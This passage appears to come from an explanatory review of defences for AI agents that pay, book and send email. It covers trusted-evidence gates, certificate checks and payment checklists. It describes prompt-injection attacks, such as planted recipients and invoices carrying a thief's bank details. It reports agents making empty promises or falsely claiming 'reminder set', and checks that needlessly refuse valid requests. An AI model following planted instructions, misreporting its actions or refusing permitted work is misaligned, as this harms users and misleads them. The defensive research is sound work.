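The paper divides what an agent reads into trusted observations, K, and external observations, G. K includes the user's request, the application's policy and the tool descriptions. G includes invoices, web pages and tool results, along with anything the agent writes after reading them. An action is admissible if K permits the operation and its target, and K or G supports the other values.

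*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) applies a similar principle to longer tasks. If a user asks an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's identifier but may not add a second recipient. If an address first appeared in planted text, its appearing again later in the task does not authorize the agent to use it. In the paper's four main tests, attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time.

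The system in *PROVISO* learns this distinction instead of applying a fixed rule. A small trained network estimates the value of the proposed action and of an alternative, such as refusing or paying account B, and chooses the better one. In a test of roughly 700 tool calls, it missed one unsafe call and blocked five legitimate ones. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.28% of the time, and the agent completed 85.4% of users' tasks while under attack.

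The researchers got the AgentDojo result by running both alternatives in a copy of the environment before choosing. The consultant's agent cannot test two purchases in a copy of an airline's reservation system. The network also needs labelled examples from each new setting, and the researchers did not test it against attacks designed to defeat it.

An agent may also supply a wrong value because it misread a page, even if nobody planted an instruction there. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Hallucination as Exploit*, therefore accept nothing the agent writes as evidence. Separate programs read the page's code, the text in its image and the structure browsers provide for screen readers. These programs issue certificates that each record a fact, its location, its source and the program's confidence in it.

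Each kind of action requires certificates for particular facts. An email needs a trusted recipient, a body that follows the user's intent and an allowed attachment. The gate has three possible decisions:

- **Allow**, if acceptable certificates cover every required fact.
- **Ask**, if the evidence is incomplete but someone could reverse the action.
- **Block**, if the evidence contradicts the action or a required source is missing.

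Nobody can reverse a sent email, so this rule gives the consultant no chance to fill a gap in the evidence. That seems too strict, because she may know the missing fact. A designer could have the agent ask her about irreversible actions too, as long as it doesn't send the email without her answer.

In 200 prepared tasks, the gate stopped all 140 unsafe actions and allowed all 60 legitimate ones. In a browser test with 120 tasks, it stopped all 85 unsafe actions, but five of the 35 legitimate tasks failed. When only one of the three programs supplied evidence, 40% of the attacks that relied on a false belief succeeded.

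The zeros follow from the gate's rule and depend on the certificates and lists being right. Zhang and colleagues bound the probability that an unsupported claim leads to an allowed action by

δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

where δ_schema is the chance that the list omits a necessary fact, δ_impl is the chance that a software fault bypasses the gate, and ε_p is the chance of a false certificate for an unsupported fact p. The list is a serious weakness. When GPT-5.4 wrote lists for 12 new tools, it included only 46% of the necessary facts by a strict count. Further testing and an expert's review filled the gaps, and the review took less than a minute per tool.

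### Checks for a payment

Suppose the consultant hires an interpreter for her client meeting at a fee of €400 and later asks her agent to pay the invoice.

| What to verify | Authoritative source | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The interpreter's entry in her own records | Ask her whom to pay |
| Bank details | The account she has paid before, or one the interpreter has confirmed by phone | Hold the payment until someone confirms the new account |
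| Amount | The fee they agreed, compared with the invoice | Ask her about any difference |
| Currency | The agreement, compared with the payment request | Return the request to the agent for correction |
| Duplicates | The bank's record of payments, matched by invoice number | Block a second payment, or wait if the first is unresolved |
| Authority | The service that recorded her approval or mandate | Block the payment and ask for new approval |

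Changed bank details need the most care, because a thief can copy a genuine invoice and replace only the account number. Nothing on the invoice, including the phone number, can prove that the change is real, so a consultant paying an interpreter has to confirm it by calling the interpreter on a number the consultant already had. A check that only refuses unfamiliar accounts would stop the thief, but it would also leave the interpreter unpaid after changing banks.

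Some banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account. This can reveal that the account belongs to someone else, but it may not help if a thief has opened an account in a similar name.

An idempotency key prevents a retry from making the same payment twice, but it doesn't help if an interpreter sends a reminder for a €400 invoice and the agent treats it as a new bill with a new key. Blocking any second payment of €400 to the interpreter would prevent that mistake, but it would also block a real invoice for a second day's work. Comparing invoice numbers distinguishes the two cases, unless the interpreter has reused a number.

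A checkpoint before a payment needs to verify both the amount and the currency. If the agent enters 400 for a payment in euros and the form defaults to dollars, a check on the number alone would pass the wrong payment.

### Checks for a booking

| What to verify | Authoritative source | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | The name on her passport | Ask her, and do not guess a spelling |
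| Dates | Her request, compared with the meeting in her calendar | Ask her if they disagree |
| Fare conditions | The airline's rules for this exact fare | Block the purchase if the fare is nonrefundable or the rules are missing |
| Price and availability | The airline's reservation system, at the moment of purchase | Stop the purchase and search again, or ask her if every fare is too high |
| Cancellation terms | The hotel's terms for this exact rate | Choose another rate, or ask her to accept the terms |

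The software should compare the flight's landing time with the meeting's start time, not just the dates, because an overnight flight may leave on Monday and land on Tuesday. It should use the time zone at each place for this comparison, and convert the hotel's cancellation deadline to the consultant's time zone before showing it to her.

A comparison site may call a fare "flexible" when the airline charges a large fee for changes. The site is useful for finding the flight, but only the airline's rules establish the conditions. Lin and colleagues' requirement also applies here, so the refund terms for one fare do not justify buying another, even on the same flight.

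The agent can verify the traveller, the dates and the fare rules early, because they seldom change within minutes. Only the airline can confirm the price and the seat, and it must do so as it issues the ticket. If the agent leaves every check until then, the offer may expire while the consultant answers a question about her middle name.

### Checks for a notification

| What to verify | Authoritative source | If the check fails |
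|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Her address book and earlier messages with the client | Ask her, showing the full addresses |
| Attachments | The file and version she named | Ask her which file she means |
| Origin of the contents | The software's record of the files and pages the agent used | Hold the message if a private or unknown source contributed |
| Truth of the statements | The record for each fact, such as the issued ticket | Correct the draft, or remove the statement |
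| Promises | The agent's tools and scheduled tasks | Arrange the promised action first, or rewrite the message |

A file's name does not prove what the file contains, as Hossain and colleagues showed with report.csv. Verifying where the contents came from requires a record that tracks information across steps, such as the one in *Cordon*.

The email requirements in Zhang and colleagues' system cover the recipient, the user's intent and the attachment, but don't include a separate check that the email's contents are true. The consultant asked for an email about her arrival, so a message with the wrong time could meet all three requirements. To catch the error, the software has to compare the time in the email with the issued ticket.

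The agent can't check some statements against a record. For example, there may be no document showing whether the consultant's office has agreed to a discount. The agent should leave such a statement out unless she confirms it. By contrast, Air Canada's own web page contradicted what its chatbot told Jake Moffatt, so a check could have caught the error.

### Promises that no software will keep

The agent might end its email with "I'll let you know if the flight is late." The client may then wait for a message that no software is going to send. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or running schedule could carry it out at the right time. Software can test for this before the message leaves, because the answer depends on how someone configured the agent. The promise can fail in three ways:

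- **Capability:** the agent has no tool for the action, such as a way to send text messages.
- **Timing:** the agent will not be running at the promised time and cannot schedule anything.
- **Delegation:** another person has to act, and the agent has no way to assign the work.

If the agent has a suitable tool, the test also requires it to use the tool in the same turn. The agent fails if it promises to send a reminder but never schedules one, or if it falsely reports something like "reminder set".

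Tang and colleagues gave four small open-weight models 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay rent the next morning, and compared five set-ups.

| What the agent could use | Replies with an empty promise, an unscheduled action or a false report |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and memory between conversations | 28.8% |
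| Basic tools and a way to assign work to staff | 23.7% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in only 4.4% of replies without tools, mostly because it admitted what it couldn't do. It also judged all the replies, including its own, and a comparison with human labels showed that it flagged too many failures. The estimated true rate for the small models without tools was at least 31.5%. Every request invited a promise, so ordinary conversations would contain far fewer failures.

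Customer-service agents may need the delegation test most. When the small models had no tools, 27.3% of the promises they made as a utility company's support agent depended on a colleague they could not contact, compared with 1.3% of those they made as a general assistant.

The researchers tried three remedies. Telling the small models when they would run and what they could do reduced failures from 45.9% to 25.0% when the models had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions to schedule the action or decline reduced failures with a scheduler by 4.4 percentage points, but the models also refused 8.8 points more of the requests they could have met. Having the model rewrite each reply that the judging software flagged reduced failures by 12.5 points and increased needless refusals by only 0.8 points.

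Rewriting the email would suit a checkpoint if the email is already waiting in an outbox. But the rewrite only removes the promise, and the client would still like to hear about a delay. If the agent has a scheduler and can check flight status, it is better to return the email to the agent and hold it until the agent has scheduled the update.

### What each added check costs

The three lists contain 16 checks. If each one wrongly stops 1% of valid requests, and the mistakes are independent, a trip that needs all 16 has about a 15% chance of at least one needless interruption (1 − 0.99^16). At 5% per check, the chance is 56%.

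Computing time matters less than the time spent waiting for people, which is much longer. Zhang and colleagues' gate typically took 2.4 microseconds per decision, and collecting the evidence took less than 200 milliseconds per task. The interpreter may not answer the phone until the next day, but a flight offer may expire within 30 minutes.

A designer therefore has to decide what happens if nobody answers in time. For the flight, the agent can place a hold if the airline offers one, or let the offer lapse and search again. The payment to the interpreter's new account should wait even if it becomes overdue, because the consultant can apologise for a late payment more easily than recover €400 from a thief.

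A full check can also make new mistakes when its evidence is incomplete, as one of Im's gates did.

### A minimal check or a full one?

The best evidence for a minimal check is Lim and colleagues' banking gate, which worked by looking up a single event. Developers can test such a rule thoroughly and explain a refusal to the user in one sentence. A bank or airline can also apply a minimal check without receiving the consultant's calendar and private messages, which a full check might require.

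The argument for a full check is that a right action and a wrong one can produce the same tool call, as with the consultant's "2:10 p.m." Similarly, an invoice that lists a thief's account number can lead to a payment that looks ordinary.

*PROVISO* gives some support to this argument with a test of how well guards detect unsafe tool calls. The test uses F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a guard misses unsafe calls or raises false alarms. General-purpose guards scored below 65. The researchers suggest this is partly because these guards judge a call's content without enough of its context. A guard that uses the interaction history scored 92, and the researchers' own system scored 99. But they trained their system on examples from the same benchmark, so the extra context may explain only part of the difference.

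A designer can use different checks for different actions. A refundable hotel room may need only a check of the name, dates, price and terms, while a payment to a new bank account justifies a phone call.

To find out which checks are worth adding, researchers could run the same proposed actions through a minimal check and then add one kind of evidence at a time. For each addition, they would measure the extra wrong actions it stops and the extra valid actions it blocks or delays past a deadline. An added check is worth keeping if

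b × g × L > (1 − b) × h × C

where b is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, g is the share of those that only the added check stops, and L is the average loss from one of them. On the other side, h is the share of valid actions that the check needlessly stops or delays, and C is the average cost of doing so.

Whether the gate is worthwhile depends heavily on b, the share of ungated actions that are wrong. In Babu and Indukuri's test, that share was 26%, so the gate would be worthwhile if a wrong action did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a needless question. If only 1% were wrong and the gate interrupted the same share of valid actions, a wrong action would have to do about 57 times as much harm. At 20 seconds per question, that is equivalent to 19 minutes of the consultant's time. An email that sends one client's confidential figures to another would easily do her more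 harm than losing 19 minutes, but a meeting request sent to the wrong colleague probably would not.
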